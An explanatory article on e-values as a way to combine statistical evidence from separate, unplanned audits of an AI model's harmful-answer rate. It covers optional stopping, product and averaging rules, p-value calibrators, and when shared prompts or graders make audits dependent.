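# Combining statistical evidence across independent AI audits using e-values

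## What is an e-value, and why would AI auditors use one?

An e-value is a number that measures how strongly a set of data counts against a hypothesis. It serves much the same purpose as the better-known p-value. The two differ most when people look at evidence as it comes in and then decide whether to collect more. Statisticians settled on the name only around 2020, though the mathematics goes back to the 1930s.

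Audits of AI systems are often piecemeal. Suppose a developer tests a language model before release, an outside laboratory tests it two months later, and a government institute tests it again after press reports of harmful answers. Each may stop early if the results look clear or continue if they look ambiguous, and there is no joint plan. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) describe a similar lack of planning within single audits in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. Scoring an AI system's output can be slow and expensive, so practitioners commonly use only 10 to 50 test cases, choose the next case based on the latest results, and decide midway when to stop. It is difficult to draw conclusions from such evidence with a known risk of error.

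### How peeking breaks a p-value

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim the tester tries to discredit. The running example is "this model gives harmful answers to at most 2% of the prompts in a certain pool". The false-alarm rate, or Type I error, is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and α is the highest false-alarm rate the tester will accept, often 5%. Power is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false. Never rejecting would keep the false-alarm rate at zero, but power would also be zero.

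A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. A tester who rejects the null whenever the p-value is at or below α has a false-alarm rate of at most α. But the p-value also depends on what other data could have been observed, which depends on the plan for collecting them. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give an example in which the null is that a coin is fair, and the record shows seven heads in eight tosses, ending with five heads in a row. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value is 0.035. If the plan was to toss until five heads came in a row, it is 0.078. If the plan wasn't recorded or never existed, nobody can say which p-value is right.

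In their other example, an analyst plans 10,000 observations, collects all of them and gets a p-value of 0.04. But he looked at the data halfway through and would have stopped if they had been lopsided enough. The p-value is therefore invalid even though he didn't stop, because the sample size was never fixed.

With most common tests, a person who recomputes the p-value after every observation and stops the first time it falls below 5% will reject a true null hypothesis with probability 1 if they can keep collecting data indefinitely. Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

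The same problem arises between organisations. If a second laboratory tests a model only because the first laboratory's result was suggestive, the usual formulas for combining p-values don't account for that dependence. In *Safe Testing*, Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) call this practice optional continuation and treat it as a normal part of research that statistical methods ought to accommodate.

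### A bet against the null

Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic E whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The definition of a p-value uses a probability instead of an expected value. If the null covers many possibilities, as "at most 2%" does, the expected value of E must be at most 1 under each of them. Large values of E are evidence against the null.

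The false-alarm guarantee follows in two lines from Markov's inequality. Let A equal 1 if E ≥ 1/α and 0 otherwise. Then A ≤ αE in every case: if E ≥ 1/α, the right-hand side is at least 1, and if not, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side cannot be negative. Taking expected values under the null gives

P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α × (expected value of E) ≤ α.

A tester who rejects the null hypothesis when the e-value E reaches 20 raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, and one who waits for 100 does so at most 1% of the time. The reciprocal, 1/E, is also a valid p-value, though usually larger than the p-value a conventional test would produce from the same data.

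The definition is easier to grasp as a bet, in which a ticket costs $1 and pays $E once the data are in. If the null is true, buyers do not profit on average. Anyone who turns $1 into $20 has either been lucky or found something wrong with the null. Shafer (2019) argues in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* that this is a more honest way to report evidence, because everyone knows that a bet can pay off by luck. The money can be imaginary, but the bettor must declare the bet before seeing the outcome.

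A p-value breaks that last rule because it corresponds to a bet that only someone who knew the result in advance could have picked. For example, a p-value of 0.02 corresponds to a bet that pays 50 to 1 if the result is at least as extreme as the one that occurred, and nothing otherwise. This is why 1/p is typically larger than a valid e-value, and why the two numbers are not on the same scale.

What should the auditor bet on? The standard answer is a likelihood ratio: the probability of the data under some rival hypothesis, divided by their probability under the null. For the running example, let the auditor suspect a harmful-answer rate of 5%. A harmful answer has probability 0.05 under the suspicion and 0.02 at the edge of the null, so each failure multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. A harmless answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, about 0.969. After n prompts with S failures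 the wealth is

E = 2.5^S × 0.969^(n − S).

To see that the game is fair, suppose the true rate is r. The expected multiplier on one prompt is then 2.5r + 0.969(1 − r), which comes to 1 at r = 2% and to less than 1 at any lower rate. One bet therefore covers the whole null. (All this assumes that the auditor draws prompts at random from the pool and grades the answers correctly.)

Shafer shows that every bet against a single probability distribution is a likelihood ratio for some rival distribution, even if the bettor has none in mind. If the rival is true, betting its likelihood ratio gives the highest expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm is the right quantity to maximise because each bet multiplies the bettor's wealth. In the example, at a true rate of 5%, log wealth rises by about 0.016 per prompt on average, so the auditor needs very roughly 180 prompts to reach a wealth of 20.

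### Evidence that survives stopping at any time

Markov's inequality covers one look at the data. An auditor who checks the wealth after every prompt needs an e-process, which is a value updated as data arrive that is still an e-value whenever the auditor stops, provided the decision to stop uses only what the auditor knows by then. The wealth in the example is an e-process for the same reason that no rule for when to leave a casino makes fair or unfavourable games profitable on average for a gambler who cannot go into debt.

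Ville's inequality turns this property into a guarantee for the whole run. If the null is true, then

P(E reaches 1/α at any time, however long the run) ≤ α.

Suppose the auditor stops when wealth first reaches 1/α, or at prompt n if that comes sooner. The stopped wealth is an e-value, so by Markov's inequality it is at least 1/α with probability at most α. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds for a run with no end. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid because it holds however often people inspect the data and whenever they stop.

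With betting, the coin-tossing example gives the same answer whether the plan was to toss eight times or to wait for a run of five. A bettor who put the chance of heads at 3/4 would have multiplied the stake by 1.5 for each head and by 0.5 for the tail, ending with about 8.5 times the original stake. A second team can also continue the bet. Shafer imagines one team getting a promising but inconclusive result, and another team, which nobody had in mind at the outset, staking the first team's winnings on a new experiment that tests the same hypothesis. That is the basis for pooling e-values from separate auditors by multiplying them.

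### Where the idea came from

The inequality is named after Jean Ville, whose 1939 thesis brought martingales, which model a gambler's wealth in a fair game, to the centre of probability theory. Ville was attacking a rival theory of probability and had no interest in testing hypotheses from data, but Abraham Wald did. Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945 updates a likelihood ratio after each observation and stops when the ratio is high enough or low enough. Ramdas and Wang simulate a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.6. With both error rates held to 5%, the best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses, while Wald's needs about 140 on average.

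Wald designed one stopping rule in advance to reach a decision. Herbert Robbins and his collaborators moved closer to the present view in the late 1960s and 1970s with methods valid at all times simultaneously, but these remained a niche topic in statistics until about 2017. Several groups then developed the same idea under different names. Shafer circulated his paper on betting scores in March 2019. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen followed in June with a general theory of testing and a case for using it in meta-analysis. In December, Vovk and Wang showed how to combine e-values and convert them to and from p-values. Ramdas and Wang recall a video call in 2020 at which five of the researchers agreed on the name "e-value", although genetics software and causal inference each already had an unrelated "E-value".

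### One auditor, 200 prompts

Suppose the auditor in the running example puts 200 prompts to the model and gets nine harmful answers, a rate of 4.5%. The wealth is 2.5^9 × 0.969^191, or about 10.1 (using the unrounded multiplier). This is below 20, so at α = 5% the auditor cannot reject the claim that the model gives harmful answers at most 2% of the time.

A conventional test would have rejected it. The table compares the two methods for neighbouring results. Its p-values are correct only if the auditor had committed to exactly 200 prompts.

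| Harmful answers in 200 | p-value | e-value (bet on 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.109 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.049 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 0.020 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 25.9 |

The conventional test rejects at eight or more failures, while the e-value rejects only at ten or more. If the true failure rate is 5%, the conventional test has power of about 79%, compared with about 55% for an e-value read once, at the end. An auditor who is certain to run 200 prompts, look at the results once and never resume testing should therefore use the conventional test.

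In exchange, the auditor using the e-value may keep testing. With wealth at 10.1, one more harmful answer within the next eight prompts would raise it above 20, and the rejection would be as valid as if the auditor had planned those extra prompts from the start. The auditor could also have stopped early if wealth had reached 20 at, say, prompt 120, and this option recovers some of the lost power. Grünwald and colleagues found something similar in preliminary experiments with the t-test, a standard test of an average. Their e-values needed somewhat more data than the classical method at a fixed sample size, but effectively about the same amount when the tester could stop early.

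An e-value of 10.1 can also be interpreted without a threshold. Ramdas and Wang borrow a scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys made for likelihood ratios, on which values from 10 to about 32 are "strong" evidence. They suggest treating an e-value above 10 roughly as one would treat a p-value below 0.01, but admit that such equivalences are quite arbitrary. The suggestion seems reasonable for a researcher deciding what to study next. However, an e-value above 10 does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, and anyone who needs a guarantee of at most 5% has to wait for an e-value of 20.

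The result also depends on the bet. If the auditor had bet on a failure rate of 10% instead of 5%, each failure would have multiplied wealth by 5 and each pass by about 0.918, and the same nine failures in 200 would have turned each dollar into 17 cents. An auditor unsure which rate to bet on can split the stake. Putting half on 5% and half on 10% would have produced about 5.1 times the starting stake. Switching to the better bet after seeing the answers voids the guarantee.

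### Which claim should be the null?

A low e-value, such as the 17 cents here, is not necessarily good news. The observed failure rate was more than twice the permitted rate, but the bettor still lost money because the bet was poor. A low e-value can mean that the null is true, that the auditor guessed the wrong rival hypothesis, or that there were too few prompts. Ramdas and Wang print the Jeffreys scale with the label "null hypothesis is supported" for values below 1, but this holds at most relative to the particular rival in the bet.

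An auditor looking for faults takes "safe" (at most 2% harmful answers) as the null, so a large e-value is evidence of a fault. An auditor who wants to show that the model is safe must therefore take "unsafe" (at least 2%) as the null and bet on a lower rate. With a bet on 0.5%, for example, each pass multiplies wealth by about 1.015 and each failure multiplies it by 0.25, so one failure cancels the gains from about 90 passes.

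Both tests can be inconclusive on the same data. Suppose an audit finds four harmful answers in 200, a rate of exactly 2%. The e-value against "safe", with the bet on 5%, is about 0.09. The e-value against "unsafe", with the bet on 0.5%, is about 0.08. These values mean only that neither test found evidence against its null. If they counted as support for the nulls, they would show the model to be both safe and unsafe.

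Zhou and colleagues build their audit method around such a pair of opposed nulls, adapted to an auditor who searches for weak spots instead of sampling at random. The model's null is that the system meets a minimum standard on every group of inputs above a certain size. Rejecting it shows that a failing group exists. The auditor's null is that the auditor's search strategy will find failing groups and stay on them within a set budget. Rejecting it shows that the system has passed this particular audit, but not that it has no failing group, since a weak search would also find none. They prove that the two nulls become exact opposites, as the budget grows, only if the search is guaranteed to close in on a failing group whenever one exists.

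## How are e-values from separate auditors multiplied or averaged?

The auditor in the running example found nine harmful answers in 200 prompts, which was not enough to reject the null hypothesis that the harmful-answer rate is at most 2%. Suppose two more auditors test the same model against the same null hypothesis. Each draws fresh prompts at random from the same pool and bets on a rate of 5%.

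| Auditor | Harmful answers | e-value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 in 200 | 10.1 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 6 in 150 | 2.8 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 4 in 100 | 2.0 | 0.141 |

None of the three auditors' e-values reaches 20, the threshold for rejecting the null at the 5% level. Their product is about 55, which exceeds the threshold, but their average is only about 4.9. Both are valid e-values here, but they rest on different assumptions about how the audits are related.

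### Why both rules are valid

Call the e-values E₁, E₂ and E₃, and suppose the null is true. If the audits are independent, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values, so

expected value of E₁E₂E₃ = (expected value of E₁) × (expected value of E₂) × (expected value of E₃) ≤ 1.

The product is nonnegative and has an expected value of at most 1, so it is an e-value.

Full independence is more than the argument needs. It is enough that the e-values are sequential, meaning that each one is valid given all earlier results. Whatever value E₁ took, the expected value of E₂ given that result must be at most 1. Then

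expected value of E₁E₂ = expected value of [E₁ × (expected value of E₂ given E₁)] ≤ expected value of E₁ ≤ 1,

and the same step with E₁E₂ in place of E₁ brings in the third auditor. In betting terms, auditor 2 stakes whatever auditor 1 ended up with, and a bet at fair odds can't increase that sum on average. Vovk and Wang describe the condition in terms of laboratories 1, 2 and so on, where each laboratory is responsible for making its own e-value valid given the results before it.

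The weaker condition lets auditors learn from one another. Auditor 2 could read the first report, see a harmful-answer rate of 4.5%, and bet on 4.5% instead of 5%. The second e-value would then depend on the first, but the product would remain valid because auditor 2 chose the bet before seeing any new answers. This would raise the second e-value from 2.8 to 3.1. The gain can be much larger when the original guess was poor. In *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, Vovk and Wang (2020) simulated data with a true average of 0.3 and a null of zero. Bettors who kept updating their guess from past data eventually overtook one who stuck to a guess of 0.1.

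The average needs no condition on dependence at all. Take weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that are nonnegative and add up to 1. Expected values add up however closely the quantities are related, so

expected value of (w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₃E₃) ≤ w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1.

This holds even if all three auditors used the same prompts, or if one copied another's answers.

Whoever pools the e-values must fix the weights before seeing them. Weighting each auditor by the planned number of prompts would give 5.8 in the example, which is valid if that weighting was chosen in advance. Choosing the weights afterwards amounts to reporting the largest e-value, which is not itself an e-value. Suppose each of three independent auditors buys a ticket that pays 20 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise. Each ticket is fair, but the probability that at least one pays 20 is about 14%.

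### Which rules cannot be beaten

The plain average of the auditors' e-values is valid under every form of dependence. Vovk and Wang proved that if another rule is also valid under every form of dependence and treats all auditors alike, the average is at least as large whenever that rule gives a result above 1.

The proof uses a counterexample, which can be built from the three auditors' numbers. Suppose someone proposes a rule that combines 10.1, 2.8 and 2.0 into 6, where the average is 4.9. Suppose also that, with probability 1/4.9, the three auditors get these numbers in random order, and otherwise they all get zero. Each auditor's expected value is 4.9 × 1/4.9 = 1, so all three have valid e-values. The proposed rule ignores the order, so it gives 6 with probability 1/4.9. Its expected value is therefore at least 6/4.9, or about 1.2, which is above 1, so the rule is not valid.

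In 2025 Ruodu Wang removed the restriction to rules that treat everyone alike. Any rule F that is valid under arbitrary dependence satisfies

F(e₁, …, e_K) ≤ 1 + w₁(e₁ − 1) + … + w_K(e_K − 1)

for some nonnegative weights that add up to at most 1. The right-hand side describes a bettor who splits one dollar among the auditors and perhaps keeps some of it in a pocket. Wang's proof used heavy machinery, and Clerico (2025), in *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions*, replaced it with a short argument. Any random mixture of outcomes that averages to 1 for every auditor describes a set of valid e-values, so F can't average more than 1 over that mixture. The smallest concave function lying above F is therefore at most 1 at the point (1, …, 1). A plane that touches this concave function there lies above F everywhere, and the formula for the plane is the weighted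 average.

For independent e-values, the product is the best rule in a similar but weaker sense. Vovk and Wang showed that if every e-value is at least 1, no valid rule gives more than the product. Suppose the three auditors had made independent all-or-nothing bets that pay 10.1, 2.8 and 2.0, with probabilities 1/10.1, 1/2.8 and 1/2.0. All three pay off with probability about 1/55, so a rule that combined these payoffs into 60 would have an expected value above 1 and would be invalid. The theorem does not apply when any e-value is below 1, which is nearly always the case in a large pool.

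Many rules lie between the two. For sequential e-values, Vovk and Wang characterised all the rules that no other rule beats. They are the betting strategies of the form

(1 − λ₁ + λ₁e₁) × (1 − λ₂ + λ₂e₂) × … × (1 − λ_K + λ_Ke_K),

where λ_k is the fraction of current wealth that the pool stakes on auditor k. The pool may choose each λ_k in light of the earlier e-values. Staking everything each time gives the product. The average also belongs to this family, which is less obvious: it is what a bettor gets by staking the same fixed sum, 1/K of the original dollar, on every auditor. Another member takes the product for every pair of auditors and averages over the pairs.

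If the e-values are fully independent, more rules for combining them are available, because the person combining them may examine them in any order and use each result to choose which one to examine next. Vovk and Wang left open which rules cannot be improved on in that case.

An analyst can also combine the two operations. If auditors 1 and 2 had shared a set of prompts, the analyst could average their e-values to get 6.4, then multiply by auditor 3's 2.0 to get about 12.7. This is valid as long as auditor 3 used fresh prompts.

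### One bad bet

One auditor's bad bet can sharply lower the product. Suppose auditor 3 gets the same four harmful answers in 100 prompts but had bet on a rate of 20%. Each failure now multiplies wealth by 10 and each pass multiplies it by about 0.816, so the e-value is roughly 0.00003.

| Rule | Auditor 3 bets on 5% | Auditor 3 bets on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 55.1 | 0.001 |
| Average over pairs | 17.8 | 9.3 |
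| Half of current wealth on each auditor | 15.5 | 5.2 |
| Average | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The product falls from a clear rejection to almost nothing, while the average hardly moves. An e-value of exactly zero would be worse, because the product would stay at zero whatever later audits found. Ramdas and Wang suggest that scientists who pool their results either agree beforehand to use e-values that can't be zero or stake only part of their wealth on each study. If they stake half, a single auditor can reduce the accumulated evidence by at most half. But staking half also weakens the evidence when all three auditors bet sensibly. In the table, it then gives 15.5, which is too low to reject, while the ordinary product is high enough.

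When the e-values are independent, the product also has the largest variance of any rule that keeps the full expected value of 1 under the null. Ramdas and Wang illustrate the effect with an example in which the null is false and each study yields an e-value of 4 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 2. The product of ten such e-values is 0 unless all ten equal 4, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. Betting only a third of the current wealth on each study either doubles that wealth or reduces it by a third, which compounds to long-run growth of about 15% per study.

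One proposed default for sequential e-values sets each stake at the fraction that would have worked best on the earlier e-values, perhaps with a cap of one half. It seems better suited to long series than to a handful of audits, because the first auditor has no earlier e-values to base a stake on and so gets a stake of zero. With a cap of one half, the running example would give 2.8, because the stake on the auditor with the strongest evidence is zero.

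For three audits, it seems more sensible to agree on a reasonable bet and then multiply the e-values. Likelihood ratios like these are never exactly zero, and an agreed protocol could have ruled out the guess that weakened the result in the table.

### Deciding on the next audit after seeing the last

The product rule makes optional continuation possible. Suppose auditor 2 runs an audit only if auditor 1 finds something. If auditor 2 doesn't run one, E₂ is set to 1, which leaves the product unchanged. If auditor 2 does, the expected value of E₂ given the first result is at most 1. The condition for sequential e-values holds in both cases, so nobody has to know in advance how many audits there will be, how large they will be or who will pay for them.

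The running product is also an e-process, so the pooled test may reject the null the first time the product reaches 20. In the example, the product is 10.1 after the first audit and 27.9 after the second, so the test could have rejected the null then and made the third audit unnecessary. If auditor 3 had still made the bad bet on 20%, the final product would have been 0.001. Rejecting at the second audit would still have kept the false-alarm rate within 5%, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the product ever reaches 20 under the null.

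Ramdas and Wang illustrate this with a series of vaccine trials that nobody planned as a whole. One country runs a trial with impressive results, a second adds its own trial before approving the vaccine, and a third, which had not been considering the vaccine, then joins. Wealthier countries might act when the combined e-value passes 20, while poorer ones that can't afford a trial wait for 100.

For the combined e-value to be valid, every audit that starts must contribute its result to the pool, however disappointing. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and each audit is a fair bet whose e-value is 2 or 0 with equal probability. If only the winning audits are published, five of them multiply to 32, which counts as evidence against the null even though it is true. Each auditor must also fix the bet before the new data arrive, and the rule for combining the next result must be fixed by then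 too.

Another condition, easier to break by accident, is that an auditor may not run a conventional test at the 5% level first and turn to e-values only if it fails to reject. The conventional test already uses up the whole permitted false-alarm rate, so the e-value would add a second chance of a false alarm. An auditor who might later want to combine evidence with other auditors has to start with e-values.

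### What a rejection establishes

Any pooled e-value tests the global null, the hypothesis that the null is true in every pooled study. The validity proofs rely on all three e-values having expected values of at most 1, so a large product or average is evidence only against that joint assumption.

In the running example, all three auditors test the same claim about the same model and pool of prompts, so the global null is that claim. A product of 55 rejects it, so the auditors can conclude that the model gives harmful answers to more than 2% of these prompts. The rejection doesn't show that the rate is 5%, which is only the rate they bet on, and it doesn't apply to other prompts. Estimating the rate requires an interval, and an anytime-valid interval is wider than a conventional one.

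If the auditors used different prompt pools, say one on weapons, one on self-harm and one on fraud, there are three null hypotheses, and rejecting the global null shows that the model exceeds 2% on at least one topic. The product of 55 doesn't show which topic or how many, since e-values of 55, 1 and 1 would have given the same result. Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026), in *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis*, use averages to test a global null in research on technology and teenagers' wellbeing. Their null is that a given technology has no association with any of the outcomes, and a large average is evidence of an association with at least one.

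Finding out which claim failed requires testing each one while allowing for the number of tests. For independent or sequential e-values, Vovk and Wang multiply each e-value by every other e-value in the pool that is below 1. None of the three is below 1 here, so they stay at 10.1, 2.8 and 2.0. None reaches 20, so the auditors could report that the model fails on some topic but not which one. The adjustment for arbitrary dependence is harsher. It lowers each e-value to the smallest average it can form with any group of the others, which takes auditor 1 from 10.1 to 4.9.

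Whether a set of e-values can support a broader claim about a system's safety is a separate question, which a later section takes up.

### How p-value methods compare

If the three auditors had fixed their sample sizes in advance, an analyst could add up the counts. The total is 19 harmful answers in 450 prompts, and at a true rate of 2% the probability of 19 or more is 0.0022. The reciprocal of the product of the e-values, 1/55 or about 0.018, is also a valid p-value, but it is about eight times as large.

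An analyst who has only the separate p-values can combine them with Fisher's method (1932), which starts by multiplying them. Here the product is about 0.00023, but it can't be used as a p-value itself because a product of several numbers below 1 is often small by chance. To correct for this, the method takes −2 times the logarithm of the product, which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom for K studies if the p-values are independent and uniform under the null. The resulting combined p-value is 0.010.

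The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of studies, which gives 0.061 here. Like averaging e-values, it is valid however the studies depend on each other. Simes's method, a refinement for independent p-values, gives the same result here.

| Method | Pooled result | Rejects at 5%? | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial test on the total count | p = 0.0022 | Yes | Independent audits, with number and sizes fixed in advance |
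| Fisher | p = 0.010 | Yes | Independent audits, with number and sizes fixed in advance |
| Product of e-values | 55 (1/55 = 0.018) | Yes | Each e-value valid given earlier results |
| Bonferroni | p = 0.061 | No | Number and sizes fixed in advance, any dependence |
| Average of e-values | 4.9 (1/4.9 = 0.20) | No | Weights fixed in advance, any dependence |

How much power does the product give up? With 450 prompts, the conventional test rejects at 15 or more harmful answers and the product at 18 or more. If the true rate is 5%, the conventional test has power of about 96% and the product about 86%. If the true rate is exactly 2%, the conventional test raises a false alarm 4.0% of the time and the product only 0.5%, far less than it is allowed to. (These figures are for a product that the pool reads once, after all 450 prompts.)

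The unused allowance lets auditors check the results early and continue testing later. The 0.0022 figure is correct only if all three audits would have gone ahead at these sizes whatever the first one found, but the e-value of 55 is valid without that assumption.

Fisher's method does need this assumption, as Ramdas and Wang point out. When the assumption fails, the size of the error depends on the rule for continuing. Suppose laboratory 1 rejects if its p-value is at most 5%. Otherwise laboratory 2 runs its own study, and the two reject if Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of at most 5%. If the null is true and the p-values are uniform, the false-alarm rate is 7.6%. The rate rises with each laboratory added under the same rule, and approaches 100% as the number of laboratories grows without limit.

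E-values also let readers choose α after seeing the result while still limiting their expected loss from false alarms. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1/α, so that a mistaken rejection at 1% is five times as bad as one at 5%. Ramdas and Wang show that, under the null, someone who picks α after seeing the data and rejects when the e-value is at least 1/α has an expected loss of at most 1. Ordinary p-values don't provide this guarantee. In the example, a reader with α = 5% and a stricter one with α = 2% could both reject based on the e-value of 55, without having announced a threshold in advance.

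The product of e-values can lose its disadvantage in power as studies accumulate. Vovk and Wang simulated 10,000 observations with a true average of −0.1 and a null of zero, treating each observation as a separate study. The product was smaller than the reciprocal of Fisher's p-value for about the first 2,000 observations, then caught up. The comparison somewhat favors the product, because its bets used the true average, while the p-values needed only its direction. In the same experiment, the average of the e-values had not reached even a modest level of evidence after 1,000 observations, and neither Simes's method nor Bonferroni's had come close to significance.

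Averaging e-values is a poor substitute for multiplying them when many studies each contribute a little evidence. Averaging makes more sense when the auditors may have used the same data, or when there is likely to be one very strong result among several weak ones.

### When an auditor reports only a p-value

Many auditors will publish only a p-value. Whoever combines the audits can convert it into an e-value with a calibrator, a decreasing function f for which the area under the curve between 0 and 1 is at most 1. This works because a p-value is at worst uniform between 0 and 1 under the null, and the expected value of f at a uniform random point is the area under its curve.

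The tempting choice f(p) = 1/p fails because the area under it is infinite. Two popular calibrators are the inverse root,

f(p) = 1/√p − 1,

and a mixture,

f(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²).

For the three auditors, the inverse root turns the p-values 0.020, 0.082 and 0.141 into e-values of about 6.0, 2.5 and 1.7. Their product is 25, which is still enough to reject the null at 5% but less than half of the original 55. The mixture gives e-values of 2.9, 1.4 and 1.1, with a product of only 4.4.

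For p-values under 0.3, the mixture gives a larger e-value than the inverse root only below about 0.0002. Rognon-Vael and Rossell recommend the mixture based on regression simulations with up to 10,000 observations, where many p-values were tiny. Ramdas and Wang remark that calibrators that do poorly on very small p-values can still be useful for multiplying many independent results, and the example supports this. The inverse root is probably the better choice for a pool of small audits. Whoever combines the audits must choose one calibrator before seeing the p-values, because choosing between 25 and 4.4 afterwards would void the guarantee.

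Converting a p-value to an e-value weakens the evidence from a single study. With the inverse root, the p-value has to be about 0.0023 or lower before the e-value reaches 20. Tests based on the two calibrators were also cautious in Rognon-Vael and Rossell's logistic regressions, where they rejected true null hypotheses only 0.1% to 0.6% of the time at α = 5%. Rognon-Vael and Rossell found that e-values had little advantage over adjusted p-values for screening many hypotheses at once, and concluded that they were mainly useful for combining evidence across hypotheses or datasets.

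Converting a p-value to an e-value and back is worse. In Ramdas and Wang's example, the inverse root turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9, and the reciprocal turns that into a p-value of 0.11. In *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020), Vovk, Bin Wang and Ruodu Wang call it "a poor procedure" to convert several p-values to e-values, average them and convert the result back, since other ways of merging the p-values do strictly better.

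Converting p-values to e-values makes it possible to combine audits even when the first audit's results prompted the second, which Fisher's method can't do. If auditor 2 fixed the sample size before starting and used fresh prompts, the p-value is valid given auditor 1's results. The converted e-value is then also valid given those results, so the two auditors' e-values can be multiplied. But if an auditor checked the data during the audit and stopped when the results looked favorable, the p-value is invalid, and so is the e-value converted from it.

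Auditors can avoid most of the loss from converting p-values by publishing their counts. If an auditor reports "9 in 200", anyone pooling the audits who had already chosen a bet of 5% can compute the e-value of 10.1 directly. Converting the p-value of 0.020 with these two calibrators gives at most 6.0.

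## When are audits independent enough to multiply?

Multiplying the three auditors' e-values gave 55, while averaging them gave 4.9, but an analyst may multiply only if each e-value is valid given the results before it. Separate ownership does not guarantee this. If two rival laboratories download the same list of prompts, the second result is largely a copy of the first. An analyst may, however, multiply e-values from two employees of one laboratory if each draws fresh prompts at random. Organisational independence matters for other reasons; for example, an auditor paid by the developer may go easy on the model.

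The randomness in an audit comes from the draw of prompts, the model's choice of words and sometimes the grading. Auditors can share anything fixed, such as the model under test or the pool of prompts they draw from, without making their e-values dependent. If they share any of the randomness, their e-values become dependent, but the average is still a valid e-value. Averaging does not fix a shared error, such as a grader that flags harmless answers, because each e-value is then invalid on its own.

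### Scoring the same outputs twice

Suppose two auditors unknowingly score the same 200 outputs and get the same e-value, E. An analyst who multiplies their e-values gets E², which reaches 20 whenever E reaches √20, or about 4.5. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this under the null hypothesis is at most 1/√20, so the guaranteed bound on false alarms rises from 5% to 22%. With five copies of the same audit, E only has to reach 1.8, and the bound is 55%.

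How much double counting raises the false-alarm rate depends on the bet. An all-or-nothing bet that pays √20 with probability 1/√20 produces the full 22%. In the running example, nine harmful answers in 200 give an e-value of 10.1. Counting it twice gives 102, so nine failures are enough to reject instead of ten. If the true rate is 2% and the auditors look only once, after all 200 prompts, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.7% to 2.0%. It stays below 5% only because the original test's rate was so far below that limit. If auditors check after every prompt and can continue indefinitely, the original rate is closer to 5%, and double counting would raise it to between 9% and 22%.

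The squared number is also not a valid e-value. At a true rate of 2%, its expected value after 200 prompts is about 7,900, when it should be at most 1. Multiplying it by the result of a third audit would carry the error forward.

Averaging two copies of E gives E, which is valid but adds no evidence. If the auditors publish an identifier for each prompt, the analyst can do better by counting each output once. Suppose 50 of auditor 2's 150 prompts also appeared in auditor 1's sample. The analyst drops those 50 from auditor 2's record, regardless of their results, recomputes auditor 2's e-value from the remaining 100, and multiplies it by auditor 1's e-value.

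### What audits can share

Audits can contain duplicate data without anyone copying. A server may store a model's answers and return the stored copy when it receives the same prompt again. Testers often switch off the randomness in a model's answers to make results reproducible, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Test software may also use a default seed to choose its "random" prompts, so two auditors who install it will draw the same sample.

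Collecting fresh answers to the same prompts removes only some of the dependence between audits. Suppose 10% of the prompts in the pool produce a harmful answer one time in five, and the rest never do. The overall rate is 2%, so the null is true. But if auditor 1 happens to draw too many of the risky prompts, auditor 2 reuses them. The product of their two 200-prompt e-values has an expected value of about 5.4. If the null concerned only those 200 prompts rather than the whole pool, the auditors could multiply their e-values after each had finished the list, because only the model's answers would be random.

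| What the auditors share | Consequence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt pool, with separate random draws | None | Multiply |
| The same outputs, including cached or deterministic ones | Second result is a copy | Average, or count each output once |
| The same prompts with fresh answers | Partial copy | Average, unless the claim covers only those prompts |
| Test software without faults | None, if seeds differ | Multiply |
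| Test software with a fault | Every e-value may be wrong | Redesign |
| An AI judge with uncorrected errors | Every e-value may be wrong | Redesign |
| Human labels used to correct the judge | Shared luck in the correction | Average, or collect fresh labels |

Official audits can share several of these at once. The *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or pose cybersecurity risks. Participants came from eight countries and the European Commission. For leakage and fraud, they translated one English set of tasks into eight languages. Singapore ran the main tests on a platform called Moonshot, and the same two AI models judged the results. The exercise aimed to improve methods and did not use e-values. If each participant had computed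 one, multiplying them would have been a mistake, even though the participants answer to different governments, because an agent that fails a task in French may well fail it in Korean too.

Korea and Singapore later went further in separating their work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 tasks that the two countries' AI safety institutes designed together but implemented in separate test environments, to see whether the environment affected the findings. Separate environments protect against a fault in one institute's software, but the institutes still shared the scenarios and the main grading criteria, so averaging the e-values would remain the safer rule. In an earlier pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested one model on two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. Comparing platforms can expose a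 software fault, but it does not by itself provide a second independent sample.

### A judge that is slightly wrong

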